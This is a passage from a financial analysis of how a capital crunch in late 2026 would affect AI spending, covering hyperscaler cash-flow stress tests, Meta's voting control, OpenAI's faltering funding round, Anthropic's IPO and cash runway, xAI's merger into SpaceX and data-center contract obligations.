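Bond investors have been buying heavily too. Morgan Stanley found that hyperscalers had sold 19 percent of the bonds issued by investment-grade companies outside finance so far in 2026, up from 2 percent in 2025. The hyperscalers can hardly repeat that increase without paying higher interest rates. Oracle already pays more, with its ten-year bonds yielding 6.9 percent in September and its thirty-year bonds 7.9 percent.

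### A stress test for 2027

Morgan Stanley expects hyperscalers to spend more than $1.2 trillion in 2027, against roughly $1 trillion of operating cash flow. Without outside money or savings, they would have to cut planned spending by about a sixth.

The result could still exceed what they are spending now, if the figures for both years cover the same companies. Morgan Stanley's breakdown of lease commitments covers Microsoft, Oracle, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet. Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, reports that Melissa Otto of S&P Global forecasts spending of $790 billion in 2026, compared with $404 billion in 2025. Her 2027 forecast is $1.2 trillion, the same as Morgan Stanley's, so the two groups of companies are probably the same or nearly so. If her group excludes Oracle, the matching 2026 figure is closer to $850 billion.

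From a 2026 level of $790 billion, the five companies could increase their spending by 27 percent in 2027 using operating cash flow alone. But they could not put all of that cash into capex, and a crunch would reduce the cash itself. The next table subtracts several demands on it in turn, in billions of dollars. The deductions are illustrative assumptions, not forecasts.

| Step | Change | Left for capex |
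|---|---|---|
| Forecast operating cash flow in 2027 | | 1,000 |
| The companies keep paying dividends | -50 | 950 |
| A tenth of their debt and leases falls due and nobody refinances it | -77 | 873 |
| The labs fail to pay half of what they owe for computing | -60 | 813 |
| Search advertising and Meta's advertising fall 5 percent | -25 | 788 |

Dividends cost roughly $50 billion a year. Microsoft pays more than half of that, and Amazon pays none. US accounting rules already deduct interest, but not principal repayments, from operating cash flow, so interest has no separate row. A company that could not borrow would have to repay whatever debt fell due. Morgan Stanley puts the companies' debt and leases at $770 billion. Assuming that a tenth of this falls due in one year is harsh, since many of the bonds run for decades.

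The row for the labs assumes they were due to pay the five companies $120 billion in 2027, about five times what Microsoft received from OpenAI in the year to June 2026. Losing half of that would leave the companies worse off by almost the full $60 billion, because most of a data center's cost is incurred before the first customer arrives.

Google Search brought in $63.35 billion in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), and Meta's advertising brought in $63.06 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). At that rate, they bring in about $506 billion a year together, so each 1 percent fall in advertising revenue would cost the two companies about $5 billion a year. Counting all of that as lost cash slightly overstates the damage, because their taxes would fall too.

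With all these deductions, spending drops below its 2026 level once advertising revenue falls by about 5 percent. A 20 percent fall would still leave $712 billion to spend, 10 percent less than in 2026 but 76 percent more than in 2025. That would be a far worse fall than any these companies have been through. Google's revenue grew in 2009, during a global recession, and Meta's fell by only 1 percent in 2022.

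If computing per dollar rises 40 percent a year, as assumed earlier, even $712 billion would buy about 26 percent more computing than the companies bought in 2026. Their purchases of computing would shrink only if spending fell below about $564 billion, which would require advertising to fall by almost half.

A bigger danger is that operating cash flow, the first row of the table, falls short of the $1 trillion forecast for 2027. That forecast assumes that AI and cloud revenue keeps growing very fast, as it did in the autumn, when Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in a year. According to Murugaboopathy and Dogra, analysts in July expected the five companies' operating cash flow to be $340 billion higher in 2027 than in 2025. Without any of that growth, it would be about $660 billion. Dividends and debt repayments would reduce that to $533 billion, and purchases of computing would shrink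 slightly.

Paying employees partly in shares is another weak point for these companies. Alphabet gave employees shares worth $8.6 billion in the third quarter, and Meta gave them $21 billion in nine months. At those rates, the two companies pay about $63 billion a year in shares rather than cash. If share prices collapsed and the companies had to replace half of those grants with cash, they would need another $31 billion a year. Existing shareholders already bear the cost of the grants through dilution, which buybacks used to offset.

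The companies could also draw on some money that the table leaves out. They could suspend dividends, spend their savings, or sell their stakes in companies such as Anthropic, although a crunch would make those stakes worth less.

Group totals obscure large differences between the companies, which do not share cash. Oracle would have had to cut its capex by 43 percent to fund it from its own cash, while Meta would have had to cut only 6 percent. Oracle builds largely for other companies, including OpenAI, whereas Meta and Alphabet run their own frontier labs. A crunch would therefore reduce independent labs' access to computing first, leaving Google DeepMind and Meta's lab with a larger share of what remained.

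### Why shareholders may not be able to force a stop

The stress test measures what the companies could afford to spend. Shareholders might prefer to have the cash back, but at Meta they cannot force the company to return it. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13.4 percent of Meta, nearly all of it in Class B shares that carry ten votes each, which gives him 60.6 percent of the votes. Gerut (2026), in *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California*, notes that this is enough to elect every director.

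Selling new shares could weaken that control, because each new Class A share gives someone else a vote. But by the same arithmetic, Meta would have to issue new shares equal to nearly half its existing ones before Zuckerberg lost the majority, and Gerut reports that it could have raised about $700 billion before then. Zuckerberg still told the special committee that he would not support a large share sale that reduced his voting power.

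The two sides negotiated for eight months, during which the committee met 33 times and its members at one point discussed resigning. They settled on a new nonvoting Class C share, which every shareholder will receive in January 2027 and Meta can then sell. Zuckerberg agreed to restrictions on selling most of his Class C shares and to live for eight years in California or wherever Meta has its headquarters. The committee could bargain over the terms on which Meta raises money, but the deal lets Meta raise unlimited sums from investors without giving them any say in how the money is spent.

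Some shareholders are resisting. Dina (2026), in *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*, reports on a lawsuit filed in October, and PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* sets out a shareholder proposal to phase out the ten-vote shares over about seven years. Facebook, as Meta was then called, dropped a similar non-voting share plan in 2017 shortly before it was due to defend it in court. The shareholder proposal has little chance while Zuckerberg can vote against it. Neither the lawsuit nor the proposal would limit Meta's spending, although a successful lawsuit might make Zuckerberg less willing to sell shares.

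Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held just over half of the company's votes in 2025 through shares that carry ten votes each. Alphabet has also had non-voting shares since 2014. Page and Brin would have to agree to use their majority, and it is so narrow that large sales of voting shares could end it.

No founder or other shareholder holds a majority of the votes at Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle. Amazon and Microsoft give each share one vote, so large investors could replace their directors. At Oracle, Larry Ellison held a powerful block of about two-fifths of the shares in 2025. If investors turn against AI spending, they have more power over the companies that rent computing to the labs than over Alphabet and Meta, which build frontier models for themselves.

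Investors with the power to force a spending cut might still hesitate, because a cut could endanger the business that pays for everything else. Google Search's growth slowed from 19 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to 17 percent in the second and 12 percent in the third. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that growth in ad clicks also slowed. David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors, in a note that Gerut quotes, described a fear that AI is "cannibalizing the franchise". If people take their questions to a rival's chatbot, Alphabet loses the advertising revenue that now pays for its data centers.

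Outsiders can't easily test the fear that AI threatens Search. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said AI was making people search more, and that search queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years. Alphabet's managers have a reason to spend on better models either way, because the models could defend Search if AI threatens it and seem a good investment if AI helps it. Similar reasoning at several companies can keep them all spending even when each would prefer that everyone spent less.

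### Meta's retreat in 2022

Zuckerberg has cut spending under investor pressure before, even though he had majority control at the time. By early November 2022, Meta's shares had fallen about three-quarters from their 2021 peak. Revenue was shrinking slightly, and investors disliked the company's spending on Reality Labs, its virtual-reality headset division. In October, Meta had forecast 2023 capex of $34 billion to $39 billion.

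Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital owned Meta shares, published an open letter to the company that month. He asked Meta to reduce staff costs by at least 20 percent, cut capex to $25 billion a year and spend no more than $5 billion a year on Reality Labs, though he had no power to compel any of this.

Meta laid off about 11,000 people in November 2022 and announced another 10,000 job cuts in March 2023, together about a quarter of its staff. It lowered its capex forecast in steps and spent $28.1 billion in 2023, 12 percent less than in 2022. But it put more money into Reality Labs, whose operating loss rose from $13.7 billion to $16.1 billion.

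The episode suggests that even a founder with majority control can't ignore the market. Meta had positive free cash flow throughout 2022 and no trouble borrowing, yet it cut spending more than its finances required. One likely reason is that Meta pays engineers partly in shares, and they may leave if their grants lose most of their value. Investors also welcomed the cuts, and the shares rose 23 percent in a day when Meta lowered its spending forecast again in February 2023.

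But the cuts spared virtual reality, the project Zuckerberg cared about most in 2022, and they did not last. Meta's capex reached $39.2 billion in 2024, and the midpoint of its 2026 forecast is about five times what it spent in 2023. Meta now protects AI instead, and is moving money to it from Reality Labs. After a similar collapse in its share price, Meta would probably cut jobs and scale back its building program again, but keep most of the frontier lab's budget.

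Shareholders' complaints have also changed. In 2022 many of them thought Zuckerberg's favorite project was worthless, while in October 2026 they were arguing mostly about who should pay for AI and how quickly it would earn the money back. If new models disappointed for a year or two, their complaints would become more like those of 2022, and Zuckerberg might be readier to give up an expensive project because he had already done it once.

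### What managers would cut first

Alphabet and Meta made their first cuts by ending share buybacks, which freed more than $60 billion a year at Alphabet and about $26 billion at Meta. Side projects are next, but cutting them would free much less. *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that Meta expects Reality Labs to lose about $15 billion in 2027, down from $18–19 billion in 2026. The saving equals 2 to 3 percent of Meta's capex.

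After that, new sites are the easiest large item to delay. In the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet spent 60 percent of its capex on servers and 40 percent on data centers. If the third quarter had the same split, Alphabet could have closed its $9.1 billion gap by cutting data-center spending by 44 percent and still bought every server it had planned. Meta did something similar in 2022 and 2023, when it cancelled several data-center projects while switching to a design better suited to AI. Delaying a site has little effect on current research, but it leaves the company without room for new chips a year or two later.

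Rented capacity is harder to drop quickly because the companies have signed multi-year leases. They could decline to sign new ones, but that would hurt the developers and neoclouds that depend on them long before it hurt their own researchers. The hyperscalers also control the machines they rent out. If start-ups stopped buying cloud computing, Alphabet could give the idle chips to Google DeepMind at little extra cost. It would be more reluctant to take chips from paying customers, because Google Cloud's operating margin is about 36%.

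A capital crunch would still cut some research. In 2023 Meta closed a group that used AI to predict the structure of proteins, while it hired for work on language models. Research far from the main product is the most likely to be cut, but a company that sells other labs' models might also cut its own frontier model development. On the October call, Jassy predicted six to eight comparable frontier models within two to three years and described Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models, as a place to choose among them. With that many suppliers, Amazon could stop training its own frontier models and still have plenty to sell.

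Alphabet and Meta have less reason to do that and would save little by it. The earlier estimate of about $3 billion for a very large training run equals five or six days of Alphabet's capex in the third quarter. Even if the full bill is several times larger, a manager who needs to save $9 billion a quarter can cut it from spending on buildings that are not yet in use.

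## OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn 2026 sell-off

OpenAI and Anthropic have no large, profitable business outside AI to fall back on, so a loss of investor interest should hurt them before it hurts Alphabet or Meta. In October 2026, AI shares fell while both labs were seeking money from investors. OpenAI has so far raised a little over a third of what it first sought, while Anthropic completed the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record.

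The market fall was modest. The Nasdaq index fell 2.9 percent on October 30, leaving it 7.8 percent below its October 6 record (Dina 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). In the dot-com crash, the index lost more than three-quarters of its value.

### OpenAI's shrinking round

OpenAI raised money easily at the start of the year. In February it announced $110 billion of investment in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026): $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor. The round reached $122 billion in March, at a valuation of $852 billion including the new cash.

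In September OpenAI sought another $30 billion from investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion before the new money. *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI presented its price as fixed and had no lead investor. Normally, investors propose terms and a lead investor negotiates the price with the company.

| Date in 2026 | Amount sought | Valuation | Amount raised |
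|---|---|---|---|
| September | $30 billion | $1.4 trillion | |
| Late October | $30 billion | $1.25 trillion | |
| October 30 | About $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | Less than $15 billion |
| Early November | About $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | $11 billion |
| December 1 | Up to $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | About $11 billion |

Investors in OpenAI's funding round had until October 30 to commit, and some reduced their commitments as AI shares fell. The first close brought in $11 billion, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026).

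A month later, the round was still short of its target. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, summarizes a *Financial Times* report of December 1 that drew on six people familiar with the fundraising. OpenAI had given investors more time to commit. One financial adviser told the newspaper that none of their wealthy clients wanted to take part and that existing investors had faced "lots of arm twisting". This adviser's experience is only one case, but it is a bad sign for OpenAI's plan to offer shares to wealthy individuals at the same price.

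These figures measure demand at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 47 percent above March's. OpenAI could almost certainly raise more at a lower valuation. Before the new money is counted, $20 billion buys 1.6 percent of the company at $1.25 trillion and would buy 2.3 percent at March's $852 billion, so existing owners would give up only another 0.7 percent of the company to fill the round at the old price. OpenAI has reasons to resist a lower price, which would reduce the value of employees' shares and could weaken its position when it lists on the stock market, but a company that needed the money to survive would accept one.

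OpenAI has also put off its listing. In early October it ruled out listing in 2026, citing its focus on AI safety. The *Financial Times* now reports that it plans to list in the first half of 2027.

### Abu Dhabi's money and its limits

Dina reports that investors from the United Arab Emirates would probably be the largest backers, among them MGX, a state-backed investment company in Abu Dhabi. The American investment firms Founders Fund, Coatue, Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz also planned to take part. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, which supplied most of the money in February, are not on Dina's list. OpenAI may not have asked them again so soon, but there was no sign that suppliers were replacing the investors who had pulled back.

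Abu Dhabi created MGX in 2024 to invest in AI, chips and data centers, as part of a long effort to make its economy less dependent on oil. Its founding partners are Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. MGX's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who is also the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president.

MGX already owns stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. It is betting on frontier AI as a whole, so it is a steadier source of money for the field than for any single lab. If OpenAI were losing to Anthropic, MGX could let OpenAI shrink and still own part of Anthropic.

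The UAE also wants computing capacity at home. As part of the autumn deal, OpenAI would get an option to lease new capacity in the region. G42 is already building Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt data-center campus that OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. If OpenAI uses its option to lease from a company like G42, part of Abu Dhabi's investment will return to Abu Dhabi as rent, much as Nvidia's investments return to it as chip sales. The country would also gain data centers, skilled jobs and closer ties to the United States, benefits that a purely financial investor would not pay for. MGX might therefore accept a price that other investors refuse.

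But MGX is small relative to the labs' needs. Stanciuc puts the UAE group's possible share of the round at up to $10 billion and says MGX raised close to $50 billion in 2026. To the extent that this money came from other investors, MGX would also find it harder to raise more in a capital crunch. Mubadala is larger, with more than $300 billion in assets, but most of that is already invested and would be worth less in a crash.

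Oil income also constrains Gulf investment. A recession deep enough to frighten investors away from AI would probably lower the price of oil too, and Gulf governments might then need their savings at home. After oil prices collapsed in 2014, Saudi Arabia withdrew tens of billions of dollars from outside fund managers to cover its budget.

The US government limits what Abu Dhabi can get in return. Exporters need a license to send advanced AI chips to the UAE, and the first large approval for G42, in November 2025, covered the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. That would fill less than a tenth of a one-gigawatt campus. A US government committee can also block foreign investments that give the investor control of a sensitive company, a seat on its board or access to its technology. MGX can avoid much of this scrutiny by taking small stakes without such rights, but then it has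 little say over what the lab does with the money.

### Anthropic's offering

In June, Anthropic filed a confidential application to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). It published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document US law requires before such a sale, on October 26, the same week OpenAI cut its target.

Most of Anthropic's widely reported net loss for the first half of 2026 was an accounting charge that took no cash out of the company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, puts the loss at $80.7 billion and the charge at $72.4 billion. Anthropic had borrowed through notes that convert into shares, and it had to record the notes at a higher value as its own valuation rose. Its operating loss was $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion.

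Anthropic had positive free cash flow, unlike Alphabet and Meta in their latest quarters. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates it at about $3.45 billion for the half-year, based on $3.93 billion of operating cash flow minus $482 million of capex. Capex was low because Anthropic rented nearly all its computing. Capex will rise because Anthropic now plans to buy the chips for some data centers that other companies run.

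An amendment on November 2 added third-quarter results. Anthropic's revenue rose to $17.0 billion, but growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent, and the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones, and recorded $2.0 billion for matching employees' donations, which used no cash. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

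Anthropic has promised to pay $895.4 billion for future computing over roughly two decades, or about 13 times its current yearly revenue. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) reports that the company expects to spend nearly half of this before the end of 2030 and must pay $69.8 billion within a year of September 30. Anthropic could avoid some of the spending, because about $213.8 billion is in contracts with exit rights or conditions that must be met before they begin. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected computing payments outside the total.

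Anthropic is counting on customers to pay for most of this, and some of them could leave in a crunch. Its five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue. Nearly half of its revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, companies that sell competing AI models and also supply Anthropic's computing power.

Investors bought Anthropic's shares anyway. Anthropic offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17. The next day it sold 980 million at $83 each, according to Krudy's *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

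The IPO price of $83 a share valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May (Inquisitr, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*). Some had hoped for $2 trillion, and the *Financial Times* reported on December 1 that the lower price had added to the pressure on OpenAI. By then the shares had already opened at $111.50 on the morning after the sale, and Anthropic had briefly been worth more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*).

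At the opening price, the shares Anthropic had sold the day before were worth $28 billion more than buyers had paid for them, a gain larger than the amount OpenAI was trying to raise. Anthropic could not have sold every share at that price, since only a small part of the trading sets an opening price. Still, investors who would not buy OpenAI at $1.25 trillion had money for a rival they preferred. The difference in the two companies' losses may partly explain that preference. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) puts OpenAI's operating losses at nearly 24 times Anthropic's.

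### How long the money would last

OpenAI does not publish its accounts, but its audited results for 2025 leaked. The journalist Ed Zitron reported them and the *Financial Times* verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of them payments to Microsoft.

Most published forecasts of OpenAI's cash needs come from the company's own projections, which *The Information* obtained. In September 2025 it reported that OpenAI expected to use up $115 billion of cash by the end of 2029. In February 2026 it reported a higher forecast, which included $25 billion in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027. Another widely quoted figure, $207 billion, is the bank HSBC's November 2025 estimate of how much OpenAI would still have to raise by 2030, rather than how much cash it would use.

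A rough estimate puts OpenAI's cash at about $80 billion at the start of 2027. This is the $122 billion round plus November's $11 billion, minus nine months of spending at the February forecast. To be cautious, it also leaves out $35 billion of Amazon's share of the round, which Amazon promised only if OpenAI met certain conditions. The estimate excludes any cash OpenAI had before March and assumes that SoftBank and the other investors paid in full.

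Anthropic's position is easier to estimate. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit on September 30. If existing shareholders sold only the 24 million shares they had planned to sell in the IPO, Anthropic received about $79 billion from it before fees, bringing the total to about $226 billion. The table assumes contract payments of $70 billion in the first year and $114 billion a year after that, which matches Anthropic's disclosures if the company pays $440 billion by the end of 2030. It also allows $20 billion a year for salaries and all other expenses.

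| Lab and assumption | Yearly shortfall | When the money runs out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, with 2027 spending half as much again over income as forecast | $86 billion | December 2027 |
| OpenAI, at its forecast for 2027 | $57 billion | Mid-2028 |
| OpenAI, held to its 2026 forecast | $25 billion | Early 2030 |
| Anthropic, with half its current revenue | $56 billion, then $100 billion | Mid-2029 |
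| Anthropic, with its current revenue and no growth | $22 billion, then $66 billion | Late 2030 |

OpenAI could probably operate for one to three years without new money, and Anthropic for about three to four. Anthropic could last about two years even if every customer left. These estimates are rough, and bad news would shorten the time each lab has, since suppliers might ask for deposits and banks might withdraw credit. A lab also has to act well before it runs out of cash. OpenAI's estimate depends on a forecast that was ten months old in December.

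The $9 billion by which OpenAI missed its revised target would cover less than two months of its forecast cash burn for 2027, and the $19 billion by which it missed its first target would cover only four. The shortfall therefore did little immediate damage. The greater risk is that OpenAI will need a much larger round by early 2028, and this shortfall may make investors more reluctant to take part.

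### Cutting growth without halting training

OpenAI's forecast shortfall for 2027 is more than double its shortfall for 2026. If it held the shortfall at the 2026 level, its money would last almost two years longer, and it would still have the computing it uses today. A lab in that position would first stop signing new contracts. It could then limit free use of its chatbot, raise prices and freeze hiring.

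Anthropic can also let short-term contracts lapse. It spent $5 billion on them in one quarter, so dropping them all would save up to $20 billion a year. But Anthropic would then have less capacity for serving customers and for research. Its contract with SpaceX is nearly as flexible. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to use SpaceX's Colossus computing clusters until May 2029, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*.

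A lab that cannot cancel its chip contracts might train more in the first months of a crunch than it did before. Suppose it must pay for 100,000 chips, uses 70,000 of them to serve customers and then loses half its customers. It must still pay for the 35,000 chips this leaves idle, and research is the cheapest use for them. The lab keeps its chips until it stops paying, and then loses all of them at once.

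Final training runs are a small part of what a lab spends on computing. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, of which $5 billion went to research, mostly experiments rather than final training runs of released models. At the earlier estimate of $3 billion for a very large run, OpenAI's $80 billion would pay for more than 25. A lab short of money would therefore cut experiments and expansion long before it stopped training new models, but with fewer experiments, those models would improve more slowly.

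### What slowed in November

Fundraising slowed and OpenAI's valuation fell, but model releases continued. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, after the first close of its funding round and before the reports that it could not fill the rest. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18.

New building plans also continued. On November 5 Google announced a $17 billion data center in Wyoming, as Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*. The same day, OpenAI pledged to pay for the electricity and grid upgrades its data centers need, and to give financial guarantees that protect other electricity users if it cancels or delays a project. The guarantees would make canceling more expensive for OpenAI, but its announcement is weaker evidence of continued building because it promised no new capacity.

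These events are weak evidence of what a longer crunch would do. The models released in November relied on chips and research that the labs had paid for months earlier, and Google made its Wyoming decision with its own money. If OpenAI had responded to the weak funding round by ordering less computing for 2028, outsiders probably would not know yet.

The sell-off was also a poor test of investors' willingness to fund AI. OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $92 billion in November, and Meta had just sold more shares than it first offered. Investors favored Anthropic over OpenAI, but they kept funding AI. In a real capital crunch, Anthropic would have had to cut its price or postpone its offering, as OpenAI postponed its listing.

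OpenAI and Anthropic draw on similar investors, so OpenAI wanted to finish its round before Anthropic listed. Some of the weakness in OpenAI's round may therefore have come from investors saving their money for Anthropic rather than from fear of AI shares, though the two causes are hard to separate. If investors still refuse to fill the round in the next few months, after Anthropic has raised its money and markets have calmed, they probably object to OpenAI's price or losses.

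Anthropic's success also makes it less sensitive to later market conditions. It already has the $79 billion and would keep it even if its share price fell. As a listed company, it can also sell more shares quickly when the price is good, as Alphabet and Meta did this year. If a crunch began in 2027, Anthropic would have several years of cash and OpenAI would have much less.

### xAI's move into SpaceX

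A lab can also stop depending on its own investors by selling itself to a larger company. In February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI with its own shares, in a deal that valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. Musk controlled both companies, so xAI did not have to find an outside buyer.

xAI was not failing at the time. It had raised $20 billion from outside investors only a month earlier, but it had used $7.8 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2025, and its plans for more data centers would have cost far more. As part of SpaceX, it could draw on income from rocket launches and the Starlink satellite internet service. In June it also gained access to a much larger pool of investors, when SpaceX raised its $75 billion at a valuation of $1.77 trillion.

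People who wanted to own SpaceX's rockets and satellites then had to pay for xAI as well. Investors who disliked xAI's spending could sell their SpaceX shares, but they could no longer withhold money from xAI alone. If SpaceX as a whole fell out of favor with investors, though, xAI's budget would suffer, possibly for reasons unrelated to AI.

Since the merger, SpaceX has also rented part of xAI's Colossus clusters to Anthropic for $15 billion a year, which is more than xAI's cash burn in 2025. If Anthropic left during a crunch, SpaceX would lose that income, but xAI could use the chips. They would still be used for frontier AI as long as SpaceX could afford to run them.

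OpenAI and Anthropic have no sister company like SpaceX, so the closest equivalent is one of the hyperscalers that already own shares in them.

### Selling a lab to a hyperscaler

At $1.25 trillion, OpenAI is too expensive for any company to buy with cash. After a crash it would be cheaper, and a buyer could pay in shares, as SpaceX did. The buyer's shares would probably fall too, but a profitable hyperscaler's shares would likely fall less than those of a lab running out of money.

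A cloud company could gain control of a lab without a takeover bid by accepting shares in place of unpaid bills. If a lab owes $20 billion for the coming year and can pay only $12 billion, the cloud company could switch off the machines, but it might not find another customer for them if other labs are also cutting back. It would do better to accept the remaining $8 billion in the lab's shares. After two or three such years, it might own enough of the lab to control it. Google is an obvious candidate for such a deal with Anthropic, which has promised to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud service.

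The labs' control structures could slow this down. Anthropic's seven founders will together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters for as long as their special share lasts, however many ordinary shares Anthropic sells. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of the directors. Most of the strategic partners' shares have no votes. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. OpenAI's board answers to a nonprofit foundation. Neither lab's ordinary shareholders could force a sale, but a company that cannot pay its bills may have to accept its creditors' terms.

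Competition authorities might object to a hyperscaler buying one of the few frontier labs. A crisis would weaken their case, because US merger policy can permit an otherwise unacceptable purchase if the target is about to fail and has no better buyer. The hyperscaler could also hire the lab's staff and license its models without buying the company. Microsoft did this in March 2024 with Inflection AI, a smaller lab, hiring most of its staff and paying about $650 million, mainly for the license. Britain's competition authority decided this counted as a merger, but allowed it.

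Inflection then stopped training frontier models, and its former chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, went on to run Microsoft's consumer AI division. This left one fewer independent lab, but the same people kept building AI at Microsoft, which had more money.

Microsoft nearly hired most of OpenAI's staff in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Within three days Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept. Altman returned to OpenAI before they did. Microsoft has even less need to buy the company now, since a 2025 agreement gives it rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. If OpenAI ran short of money, Microsoft could hire its researchers and build on the models it can already use.

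Staff departures may determine how quickly a lab has to be sold. Researchers paid partly in shares have little reason to stay while those shares lose value, and Meta or Google DeepMind could hire them one by one. A hyperscaler that wanted the whole team would have to buy the lab before it ran out of cash.

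## Data centers already under contract and the telecom crash of 2001

Many new data centers would open even in a capital crunch, because AI companies and their suppliers signed contracts for chips and buildings years in advance during the boom. A company short of money can cut only the spending that its contracts allow it to cut. Whether a particular data center opens depends on who promised to pay for it and how much it would cost to break that promise.

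### What makes up the $3 trillion

Morgan Stanley puts the commitments of the five hyperscalers, Nvidia and Broadcom at $3.1 trillion, close to the Federal Reserve's count. 董 gives the bank's breakdown.

| Type of promise | Amount | Largest known parts |
|---|---|---|
| Leases that have not begun | $1.1 trillion | Microsoft $329 billion, Meta $279 billion, Oracle $261 billion, Amazon $137 billion, Alphabet $85 billion |
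| Purchase commitments | $1.7 trillion | Alphabet $707 billion |
| Guarantees and other support | About $0.3 trillion (the remainder) | Nvidia's Ohio guarantee, up to $105 billion |

Most of the companies can easily afford the leases. If the leases run for 15 years on average, the five hyperscalers would owe about $73 billion a year, or 7 percent of their forecast operating cash flow for 2027. Oracle is the exception. Its share would be about $17 billion a year, more than half its operating cash flow for the year to May 2026.

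The purchase commitments probably include some chips twice. When a cloud company orders a server from Nvidia and Nvidia orders the memory for it, both orders can appear in the total.

Nvidia's supply orders fall due sooner than most leases. In its report for the quarter to July 26, Nvidia (2026) listed $279 billion of supply commitments, up from $119 billion three months earlier, with $267 billion due by January 2029. The total reached $390 billion by November, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). In *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, Shilov (2026) puts Nvidia's combined commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion.

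These orders could make chips cheaper in a crunch. If customers withdrew, Nvidia would still have to take much of the memory and manufacturing it had ordered, and would do better to sell the finished chips at a discount than not at all. Its gross margin was 74.8 percent in its latest quarter, so its products cost it about a quarter of what customers pay. If Nvidia halved its prices, customers could halve their chip budgets and still buy as many chips.

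### Ways out of a contract

A tenant usually can't cancel a lease just because it no longer needs the building. It has more freedom before the building opens, because many leases let it leave if the landlord finishes too late. In early 2025 the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had dropped leases for a couple of hundred megawatts, in some cases citing delays to buildings or power, and had then walked away from about two gigawatts of planned projects. Google and Meta took over some of that capacity. Tenants would find it much harder to leave so cheaply if nobody else wanted the space.

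After the building opens, the tenant can sublet it but normally stays responsible for the full rent. Suppose Northcloud, the hypothetical hyperscaler, owes $2 billion a year for a building with 15 years left on the lease, and the best subtenant offers $1.2 billion a year. Northcloud would lose $0.8 billion a year, or $12 billion over the remaining lease, and the subtenant would run the building. Northcloud could instead offer the landlord a lump sum to end the lease, or ask for lower rent. Morgan Stanley warns that if supply catches up with demand early, companies may have to renegotiate or pay for space they do not need.

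A bankrupt tenant can leave for much less, because US bankruptcy law lets it reject the lease and limits the landlord's claim for future rent. With 20 years left on the lease, the limit is roughly three years' rent, and the landlord has to share whatever money remains with other creditors. A long lease therefore protects a landlord much less if OpenAI runs out of money than if Microsoft changes its plans.

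Purchase orders are more flexible at first. Nvidia says it can cancel, reschedule or adjust some supply agreements before it places firm orders, sometimes at a cost. Once it has placed them, the cost can be large. In the first half of the fiscal year that began in January 2025, Nvidia recorded $3.1 billion in expenses for supplies it had agreed to buy but no longer needed, mostly because the US government had restricted sales of one of its chips to China.

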